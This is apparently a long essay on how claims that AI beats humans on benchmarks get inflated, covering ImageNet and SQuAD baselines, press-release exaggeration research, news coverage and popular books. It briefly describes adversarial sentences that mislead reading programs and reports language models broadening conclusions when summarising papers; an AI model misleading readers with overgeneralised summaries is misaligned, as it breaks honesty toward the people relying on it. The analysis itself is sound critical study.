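GoogLeNet was therefore already better than one trained person and worse than another. The 5.1% became the standard figure for human performance. A Microsoft team then reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), whose subtitle begins "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". On 1,500 images, the difference between 4.94% and 5.1% is about two images. The 95% interval around the annotator's score extends about 1.1 points either way, so the result couldn't show that the program was better than even this one person.

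The Microsoft paper describes the annotator's training and warns that the result doesn't mean machines see better than people in general. Later accounts soon left out both points. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), a survey of the field, gives an error of 5 to 10% for "a general human", though even the second annotator, who had practised, had a higher error rate.

The first annotator and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes. About 37% of the annotator's errors involved fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% came from not considering the right category. Small or thin objects, such as an ant on a flower stem, accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. GoogLeNet also did poorly on filtered photographs, drawings and toys. A program could get a better overall score by distinguishing more dog breeds while still missing objects that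 people recognize easily.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a much better comparison over a year. They trained five people and had 40,000 images relabelled so that each could have several correct answers. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 object categories, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model on the original test images and 10% more accurate on a newer set. By this standard, the 2015 claim was about five years early, and even in 2020 it was true only of the overall score.

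The five people did equally well on both sets of images, while every model did worse on the new one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the models' usual 11 to 14% drop to photographs with more than one valid label. Shankar and colleagues allowed several labels and still found a drop, so the rest was probably due to a real weakness in the models.

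Errors in the answer key have both exaggerated progress and concealed models' ability. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected better labels and found that recent models' gains were much smaller on them than on the old ones. But *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining errors of top models and found that nearly half weren't errors, although 40% were obviously wrong. Checking such keys still depends on very few people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates, relying partly on one annotator, that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a harder offshoot of ImageNet, have a wrong label.

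### SQuAD and the headlines of January 2018

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a string of words from the paragraph. In January 2018 Alibaba announced that its program had given the exact answer 82.44% of the time, compared with 82.304% for people. Microsoft reported 82.65% on the same test.

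*Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, quoted the company's chief language scientist as saying that "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension." A Bloomberg story, published by Fortune as *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), said the program had faced more than 100,000 questions, but that is roughly the size of the whole dataset, most of which is for training. The test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead over the human score amounted to about 13 of them.

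Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) calculated the human score in *SQuAD* by collecting answers to each test question from at least three people and marking the second person's answer against the others. People therefore supplied both the baseline and the answer key, as in CheXNet, whose lead author was also Pranav Rajpurkar. The workers who gave the extra answers earned $9 an hour, and the researchers suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes.

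Most of the "human errors" were trivial differences in wording. If one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", the first answer counted as wrong under exact match. SQuAD also has an F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2 × words shared / (words in the answer + words in the key)

SQuAD ignores "the", so the two answers have two and four words and share two. The F1 score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67, where exact match gives 0. People averaged 91.2% on this measure. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), machines didn't pass them on it until September 2018, eight months after the headlines. (The same report wrongly describes the questions as multiple-choice.)

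The human score also depended on how researchers calculated it. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, used its own method and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%, about ten points below the Stanford figure. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledged that using one person's answers had probably underestimated human performance. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg explains in Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) that the human test was meant to check the dataset's quality, not to measure how well people read.

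A single misleading sentence could make the reading programs of the time answer incorrectly. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added such a sentence to the end of each paragraph without changing the right answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A program correctly answered John Elway, but switched to Jeff Dean after the researchers added a sentence about a Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across 16 programs, the average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%.

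That figure uses the most damaging of up to five added sentences for each question. With one sentence chosen at random, the programs' average score still fell to about 47%, while people's fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. The programs were evidently relying heavily on matching words. These programs predate the ones in the January 2018 headlines, so their scores don't show how badly Alibaba's program would have done.

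The next version of SQuAD added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer, though it contains a plausible wrong answer to each. A strong program that had scored 86% on the original test scored 66% on the new one, compared with 89.5% for people. This time the human score came from a majority vote of about five answers per question, which made it a tougher baseline. Machines passed it in March 2019, ten months after the new test was released, so citing the 66% later that year would have understated how well they did.

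A benchmark's name can make its results easier to inflate. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that names like "reading comprehension" describe what a benchmark's makers hope it tests. Beating people on the benchmark doesn't show that a system is better than them at everything the name covers.

### How language benchmarks measured people

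In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked for errors in how tests of language understanding compare machines with people. They concentrated on SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Microsoft had announced in 2021 that its DeBERTa model surpassed people on SuperGLUE. That benchmark has ten tasks, including two diagnostic sets, and the best systems beat the human score on six.

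The systems answered every test question, but on most of the tasks people answered only a sample. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test. Declerck and colleagues call this comparing apples and oranges, but a random sample makes the human score imprecise without favouring either side. People got 89% on BoolQ, with a Wilson interval from about 81% to 94%, which includes the 92.4% scored by one of the top systems.

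Motivation may have mattered too. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and the researchers never stated the pay for one task. People did poorly on some of the tasks with low or unknown pay, though Declerck and colleagues had no experiment showing that pay was the reason.

The answer keys also contain mistakes. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the key marks as true a statement that washing your hair with shower gel is bad. In another question, the key marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A system trained on similar data may learn the key writers' habits, including their mistakes, and gain points that a careful reader would lose.

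Overlap between training and test questions can inflate scores even more. Declerck and colleagues cite a study of BART, an earlier language model, on the WebQuestions set of general knowledge questions. BART got 76% right when it had seen the test question in training, but less than 2% when it had seen neither the question nor the answer.

Evidence for newer models is weaker. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 exam questions to describe key terms instead of naming them. The average accuracy of six models fell by seven points, though one of them, GPT-4o, didn't get worse. The researchers take the drop as a sign of memorisation, but indirect wording may simply make a question harder, and they didn't give the reworded questions to people.

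Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but add that, without fairer tests, nobody could claim that people were still better either. Many readers of such criticism overlook that second point. A flawed comparison doesn't show which is better, so a machine that "won" one may really have been better.

A larger review suggests that these weaknesses were common. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for how researchers design a human baseline, recruit people, run the test, analyse the results and document them. They applied it to 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support reliable comparisons. These evaluations at least had a human baseline, which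 most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did not.

Company reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three included some of what the standard recommends, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none.

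### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies the distinction between competence and performance to comparisons made under unequal conditions. Competence is what a person or machine knows or can do, and performance is what it actually does under particular conditions. Someone may know a poem by heart and still forget a line on stage. Linguists and psychologists have long used this distinction for people, and Firestone argues that researchers should also apply it to machines before concluding that a failure reveals a missing ability.

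Part of an apparent difference between human and machine vision can come from giving them different tasks. In one of Firestone's examples, a neural network confidently labels images as familiar objects, while people see only meaningless patterns. The network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that an image is a pattern that slightly resembles something. Firestone and a colleague showed people the same images and asked which label a machine had chosen, and people picked the machine's answer much more often than chance.

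Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by giving machines some human limits, giving people some machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Separating test performance from underlying ability can raise or lower one's opinion of either side. When ImageNet's first annotator overlooked a category in a list of 1,000, the error was weak evidence of poor eyesight. Similarly, GPT-4's low early score on SWE-bench was partly due to the software around it and greatly understated what the model could do.

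Good performance can also hide a lack of competence. Declerck and colleagues describe tests in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the people who wrote the questions tended to use words like "not" in the false ones. Those models relied on this pattern instead of doing the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

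Defenders of a machine may blame every failure on the test conditions. Researchers can check this explanation by changing the condition and testing again. If the failure disappears, the machine already had the ability. KataGo's blind spot for looped groups persisted through several attempts to fix it, so it is hard to dismiss as an accident of the test.

### Can tests built for people measure machines?

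Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than unfair conditions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that a psychological or educational test is an instrument calibrated on a particular population. Giving it to a language model produces a number, but the number may not measure the same thing. They describe the answer to a test question with a simple model:

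X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on the question, ξ is the hidden trait, such as extraversion or reasoning ability, and ε is noise. The loading, λ, is how strongly the question reflects the trait, and α is the score when the trait is zero. Psychologists estimate these values from many people's answers. If people who are quick at long division also tend to be good at mathematics generally, long division has a high loading and is a useful test question for people. A pocket calculator would get it right every time, but you couldn't infer its general mathematical ability from that score.

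Researchers can compare two groups on a trait only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues say that researchers who give human tests to models seldom check for it.

Personality tests show how easily a score can mislead. Suppose a model answers "4" on a five-point scale to every statement. It scores 4 on extraversion for "I am talkative" and 2 for "I am quiet", which is scored in reverse. The average is 3, close to typical human averages of about 2.9 to 3.7. The model's score looks like an ordinary person's, even though its answers didn't depend on the statements.

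One defense of benchmarks, which Sühr and colleagues take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, is that they have driven progress by ranking models reliably. For example, models that score higher on the original ImageNet images also tend to score higher on new ones, even though every model's score drops. Sühr and colleagues accept this for models trained on the same data, but say it doesn't justify comparing models with people, because a model that beats a group of people on one task may lose to them on another.

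Many useful claims don't mention a trait. A hospital that wants software to find tumours needs to know how many tumours the software finds and misses, and can learn this without settling whether the software "sees". The same goes for a law firm that wants correct answers to research questions. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, these are claims about a criterion, not a construct, and a test written for people can support them if its scores predict how well the software does the task.

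That reply shows that the advice in the paper's title is wrong if taken literally, but most of the paper's argument still holds. The Oxford chatbot study showed that a model's success on written cases can be a poor guide to how well it helps the public.

Researchers could also test for invariance directly, instead of assuming that human traits do or don't apply to machines. They would need answers from a representative sample of models, and it isn't clear what that would be. Sühr and colleagues point to a public leaderboard with about 4,500 language models, many of them variants of a few originals.

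## What do press releases, headlines and popular books add or leave out?

Most people learn of a benchmark result secondhand. Researchers write a paper, a press officer turns it into a release, a journalist writes a story from the release, and an editor adds a headline. A few years later the result may turn up in a popular book. The result can be inflated at any of these steps, and CheXNet's was inflated at several. Finding out which step usually matters most requires comparing many papers with the releases and stories that followed. The best-known studies of this kind cover health research in general, not AI.

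### Tracing exaggeration in health news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They checked whether each release or story gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, presented a correlation as a cause, or applied a result from animals or cells to people.

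The researchers rated causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" scores low, "might increase cancer risk" scores higher, and "increases cancer risk" scores highest. They rated the main claims in the title and first two sentences of each release and story, then compared them with the claims in the paper's abstract and discussion. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper's. Two people independently coded about a quarter of the releases and papers and a fifth of the stories, and they agreed 91% of the time.

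| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after a sound release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Correlation turned into cause | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios in the last column are easy to misread. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

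odds = p / (1 − p)

For causal claims, 81% of news stories exaggerated when the press release did, compared with 18% when the release was sound. The odds of exaggeration were about 20 times as high after an exaggerated release (0.81 / 0.19, or 4.3, versus 0.18 / 0.82, or 0.22), but the probability was only 4.5 times as high. A journalist who wrote that exaggerated news was "20 times likelier" would therefore be overstating the result.

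Judging by the number of stories in each group, roughly 70 to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that was already exaggerated in the same way. Journalists added their own exaggeration in 10 to 18% of the stories based on sound releases. But when a release contained exaggerated advice, 42% of the stories didn't repeat the exaggeration.

Sumner and colleagues point out that this association doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. Some papers may invite overstatement, so that a press officer and a journalist would each exaggerate them independently. A causal link is still plausible, because other research shows that journalists rely heavily on releases, and the quotes and study details in these stories suggest the same. Experiments that change the releases can test this more firmly, and researchers have since run some.

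Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Of the releases that presented a correlation as a cause, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The interval around that difference runs from 9 points lower to 22 points higher, so a useful advantage remains possible. Releases with a caveat about a causal claim got into the news more often than those without one (69% versus 51%), but so few had caveats that chance could explain the gap.

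### What the replications found

Many of the same researchers repeated the study on 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015, this time with two people coding everything. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports almost the same result for causal claims, with 82% of news stories exaggerating when the release did and 16% when it did not. The result for animal research also held, at 72% and 9%.

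The result for advice did not replicate. Stories exaggerated 49% of the time after an exaggerated release and 60% of the time after a sound one, a difference that chance could explain. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the problem. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer may add a warning not to eat too much of it, and that warning counts as exaggerated advice because it wasn't in the paper. The 2014 figures for advice therefore deserve less weight than those in the other two rows of the table.

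An independent Dutch team studied 129 university releases from 2015 and 185 related news stories, and again found a strong link between exaggeration in the releases and in the stories. Unlike the British studies, it also found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. Whether exaggeration increases coverage is therefore less settled than whether it carries over into news stories. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), by the original group, found a broadly similar pattern in releases from journals.

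### Claims that are too wide in the paper itself

All these studies treat the paper as the standard, so they can't detect exaggeration in the paper itself. That is a serious gap when the papers are about AI. Nagendran and colleagues' review of 81 imaging studies found that most of the abstracts already described the software as at least comparable to doctors. The *British Medical Journal*'s release about that review, republished by Medical Xpress as *Concerns over 'exaggerated' study claims of AI outperforming doctors* (2020), adds that only 31 of the 81 called for further prospective studies or trials. The release is also a good example of how to write one, because it gives the counts behind its percentages and includes the caveats that the review may have missed studies and may not apply to other types of AI.

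Papers also inflate comparisons between programs. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) reports that more than 80% of medical imaging papers introducing a new method claim that it beats earlier ones, often based only on average scores. The estimated probability that the ranking arose by chance exceeded 5% in 86% of papers on classification (sorting images into categories) and 53% of papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or a tumour). A classification claim with a 6% chance of being wrong is probably right but still counts towards the 86%, so that figure is not the share of claims that are false. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, a review of 62 studies that used machine learning to predict cancer outcomes, found that none had a protocol available, so readers had no independent record of which analyses the researchers had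 planned before seeing the data.

Abstracts can also lead readers to underestimate AI. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or a similar broad category instead of the models tested, which were often not the best available even at the time of testing. They describe an invented but typical case in which a clinical study gives a small, cheap model bare questions, without tools or web search. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor reasonably believes it.

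Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag on an index of model capability from the research group Epoch AI, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the model tested was 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers don't include the dates of their tests, so the researchers had to estimate many of them. Among the 746 papers with a test date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The lag is real, but its size is uncertain. The researchers also didn't rerun any tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a better model would have avoided.

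### How newspapers have covered AI

Headlines about machines beating doctors are older than deep learning. Bunz and Braghieri (2022), in *The AI doctor will see you now*, describe a Wall Street Journal story from the 1990s headlined "Computer 'Brain' Outperforms Doctors in Diagnosing Heart Attack Patients". A neural network had detected heart attacks with higher sensitivity than the doctors, in a test on 331 patients with chest pain at one San Diego hospital. The headline was partly fair, since it named the task and the network did score better. But it left out that the test took place at a single hospital, and it presented the result as a contest, whereas the researchers had concluded that the network might be a valuable aid.

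Bunz and Braghieri also read 171 articles on AI and medicine that the Wall Street Journal, the Daily Telegraph and the Guardian published between 2015 and October 2019. They judged that 49 presented AI as outperforming doctors and 47 as replacing them. About 38% of the articles did one of these things or described the software as if it were a person. The Wall Street Journal did so most often, in 49% of its articles. These figures don't measure how often journalists were wrong, because an accurate report of a program beating doctors on a test would count too.

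Sometimes a headline overstates a result that the article describes accurately. The Guardian ran a 2019 story under the headline "AI equal with human experts in medical diagnosis, study finds", but the story's first sentence limited the finding to diagnoses based on images.

Coverage of medical AI seems unusually favourable. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* reports that, in one sample of 90 mostly British newspaper articles, 78 portrayed AI in health as a positive, hopeful development. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* found news about diagnostic AI far more positive than news about AI in general.

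General news coverage of AI is more sober than its reputation. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%, and more than half mentioned technical shortcomings. Grand language about revolutions was rare, and was usually limited to a sentence or two and linked to people developing the product. Journalists wrote more often about AI falling short of earlier promises, as in a New York Times article on the fate of IBM's plans for Watson.

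An article's tone was strongly associated with the sources it quoted. Among the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted no such people. The subject may explain both the sources and the tone, since a story about a new product will naturally quote its makers and a story about police surveillance will quote critics. Journalists could also supply the criticism themselves, and 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still emphasised costs.

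These results partly fit what Nielsen argued in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written when he was director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. He argued that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI and that journalists often take their claims at face value. Vicsek and colleagues found many industry sources, but also a good deal of scepticism. However, the articles they studied all predate ChatGPT, and coverage surged after its release in late 2022.

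*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers up to September 2023. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that journalists mostly presented AI as unavoidable, with an uncertain outcome, instead of simply promoting it. Magalhães argues that this still served the interests of the big technology companies and that newspapers could have given more space to people who call for resisting the technology.

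None of these studies of AI news compared each story with the paper behind it, as Sumner and colleagues did for health. The closest evidence comes from general medical news. *Critical Gaps in Medical Research Reporting by Online News Media* found that online stories usually conveyed a study's conclusions accurately, and that when a story disagreed with the research, it always overstated the findings. The stories often left out the study's limitations, its statistics and the researchers' conflicts of interest. Coverage of the MASAI trial made the same kind of omission where writers repeated the 12% reduction without its confidence interval.

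Exaggeration can also make AI look worse than it is. In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley, issued a press release headed "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The biologist Carl Bergstrom publicly criticised it. Cutts (2026) admits in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* that the headline delighted her because it was exactly what she wanted to believe. Readers who distrust AI have as much reason to check such a claim as enthusiasts have to check one about superhuman doctors.

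### Company documents and chatbot summaries

Companies often announce results without a paper, which leaves readers nothing to compare the announcement with. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined 39 factsheets in which vendors described AI products for government use. Twenty-one gave no performance results. Some others gave a single figure, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", without describing the test. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset. An official reading such a factsheet can't tell whether the claim is inflated, because there is no score on a known test to compare it with.

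When a claim starts from a published score, Shibaev and colleagues distinguish two steps by which it is inflated. First the developers generalise from their benchmarks to a capability, and then other people amplify the developers' statement. Each step can look reasonable to the person who takes it. A blogger who repeats a company's summary adds little, and the company may have added little to its scores, but the blog's readers are left with a claim much broader than the test result.

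Many people now ask a chatbot to summarise papers, which adds another retelling. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when asked to be accurate. Three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) did so in 26 to 73% of cases.

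The abstract also describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalisations. This is based on an odds ratio of 4.85. If people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, for example, the models would do so in about 55%, or 2.7 times as often. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may overgeneralise less.

### What popular books made of the same results

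Books have room for the caveats that headlines lack, but their writers usually want to make a larger point than any paper does. *The Age of AI* (2021), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, opens with AlphaZero's victory over the chess program Stockfish and reports it correctly. The book then uses the victory, with other examples, to argue that AI can reach aspects of reality that people haven't grasped and perhaps cannot. DeepMind's paper claimed superhuman play in three board games. The book moves from specific tasks to general ability, but a chess result can't settle a question about human knowledge of the world.

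Another of the book's opening examples is halicin, a compound that MIT researchers identified as an antibiotic in 2020. They trained a network on about 2,300 molecules, used it to rank a library of existing compounds, and tested the most promising ones in the laboratory. Halicin supports a broad claim better than chess does, because the network helped find something new and useful outside a game. But people chose the question, ran the experiments and picked halicin from the candidates that worked, so the paper shows a network speeding up one stage of a search.

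In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, compared the effect of AlphaGo's victories on China to the effect of the Sputnik satellite on the United States. The comparison describes a country's reaction and doesn't depend on what else AlphaGo could do. Lee also told readers that such systems were narrow. His boldest claim was an estimate that within ten to twenty years AI would be technically able to automate 40 to 50% of jobs in the United States. He based it on studies of the tasks that make up jobs rather than on a game. The period runs to 2038, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

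Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, retells the Atari and Go results in *The Coming Wave* (2023) as early signs of a much larger change. He also proposes testing whether an AI system can turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online retail business, which would be evidence about a job instead of a game. In *Deep Medicine* (2019), the cardiologist Eric Topol hoped that AI would give doctors more time with their patients, but warned that there was little evidence from real clinics. The MASAI trial has since shown that software can save radiologists a great deal of reading, but it didn't measure whether they spent the saved time with patients.

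Sceptical authors corrected several inflated claims. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell correctly explained that the famous human error rate on ImageNet came from one person, and that the reading programs tested on SQuAD only had to find an answer already present in the paragraph. She also described how badly programs did on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The best programs she described got about 61% right, where guessing would give 50%. Language models passed 90% on these puzzles at about the time the book came out.

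Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a similar case against the SQuAD headlines in *Rebooting AI* (2019), and they too were right about those programs. They also argued that software would need built-in knowledge and reasoning to understand what it reads, a forecast that has held up less well. One of their examples was a passage from a children's story, with questions whose answers the text only implies. Later language models could answer such questions without the kind of hand-built knowledge the book recommended. Marcus and Davis then helped to write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which accepted that models had beaten the test but denied that this showed common sense.

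*AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, avoids some of these problems by treating different technologies separately. It mainly criticizes software that predicts people's futures, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and it accepts that generative AI has made real progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had rechecked studies in which machine learning seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected errors such as information leaking from the test data into the training data. This is strong evidence about those studies, and the book's argument doesn't depend on applying it to chatbots.

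Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper about Grover's museum, and the sociologist Alex Hanna make more sweeping claims in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term and that language models produce text without understanding it. They are right to warn against reading human abilities into test scores. But whether a model understands is a separate question from whether it does useful work, and newer evidence on usefulness goes against them. The Penda Health clinics reported fewer errors by clinicians who had an AI tool, and agents rewrote Bun in 11 days.

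### Who gains from a larger claim?

There is much less evidence about motives, such as greed or vanity, than about the exaggeration itself. Scientists share some of the blame with press officers. Sumner and colleagues report that most universities don't issue a release until the scientists have approved it, and that in a preliminary survey a surprising number of scientists said their own releases had been exaggerated. Sumner and colleagues suggest growing competition between universities as the cause, but this is an inference.

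Researchers and press officers told the group that they sometimes described animal studies in human terms to avoid revealing which universities kept laboratory animals, a motive unrelated to attracting attention. British universities then began committing to mention animal research openly, and the share of releases with this kind of exaggeration fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014 and 2015. Bratton and colleagues think the commitment is the likely reason. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that causal overstatement has fallen too.

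Universities have a reason to want attention. *Science newswire EurekAlert! quadruples academic papers' media coverage potential* (2025), a press release, describes a Harvard analysis of 1,155 archaeology papers. Those with a release on EurekAlert!, a service that distributes research news, were four times as likely to receive coverage in the United States. The word "quadruples" presents this correlation as causal, which is the change that Sumner and colleagues coded. Press officers probably promote their most newsworthy papers, some of which would have made the news anyway.

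AI researchers may also overgeneralise for practical reasons. Shibaev and colleagues point out that running more benchmarks takes money and engineering time, and that conference papers have page limits. A team that has the resources for only one or two tests will tend to describe its result by the tests' names, and a name like "reading comprehension" makes a narrow result sound general.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives two documented cases involving companies. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, admitted in an interview that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, then used it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept the funding private until o3 was announced,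 and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Readers should have known about this conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that o3's score was false.

Branford and Kraft argue that companies oversell benchmarks for economic and political reasons. This is plausible, since a high score helps to sell a product, but they present it as a necessary assumption. A company can also believe its own inflated claim.

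Journalists under time pressure find ready-written releases attractive, which Sumner and colleagues consider part of the problem. *Technological hype and AI in journalism* argues on theoretical grounds that news organisations can gain standing by resisting hype as well as by embracing it.

The same is true of books. Lee invests in AI companies, Schmidt has invested in them, Suleyman was running one when his book appeared, and Marcus had founded two. These interests are public, but their effect on the books' arguments can only be inferred. Publishers presumably expect a book about a revolution or a con to sell better than one about a modest gain on a test set, but nobody seems to have studied whether that expectation changes what authors write.

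## When does a narrow result justify a wider conclusion?

Readers would learn very little from benchmarks if they drew no conclusions beyond the scores. Hospitals, employers and governments want to know how a system will do on tasks nobody has tested, and a language model's score on one benchmark does help to predict its scores on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics benchmarks, agreed somewhat more closely (0.79) than tests of different kinds (0.68).

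Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would lose to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that correlations look higher when the models span many years. It also required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. One score is a weaker guide for choosing between two current models, as the different winners at chess and poker in Game Arena suggest.

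### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Few models have taken the same tests. Developers stop using a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right, and the older models would score close to zero on its replacement. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to link them. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations, and assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

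score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer adjusts every C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1.

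GPT-4 is rated 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is rated 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a steepness of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Gringras and Salahshoor used that index to measure how far published tests lag behind the best models.

Ho and colleagues also checked the scale against METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. Scores on the scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithmic time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. A few single benchmarks did better, but on fewer models. Combining tests therefore seems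 to give a better basis for prediction than most single tests, although a time horizon is still a test result, not a measurement of real work.

### One ability or many?

A common factor is a single number that accounts for much of the variation in many scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest factor accounted for about half of the variation. Models that scored high on a second, borderline factor were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The title calls this factor "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were the most extreme examples.

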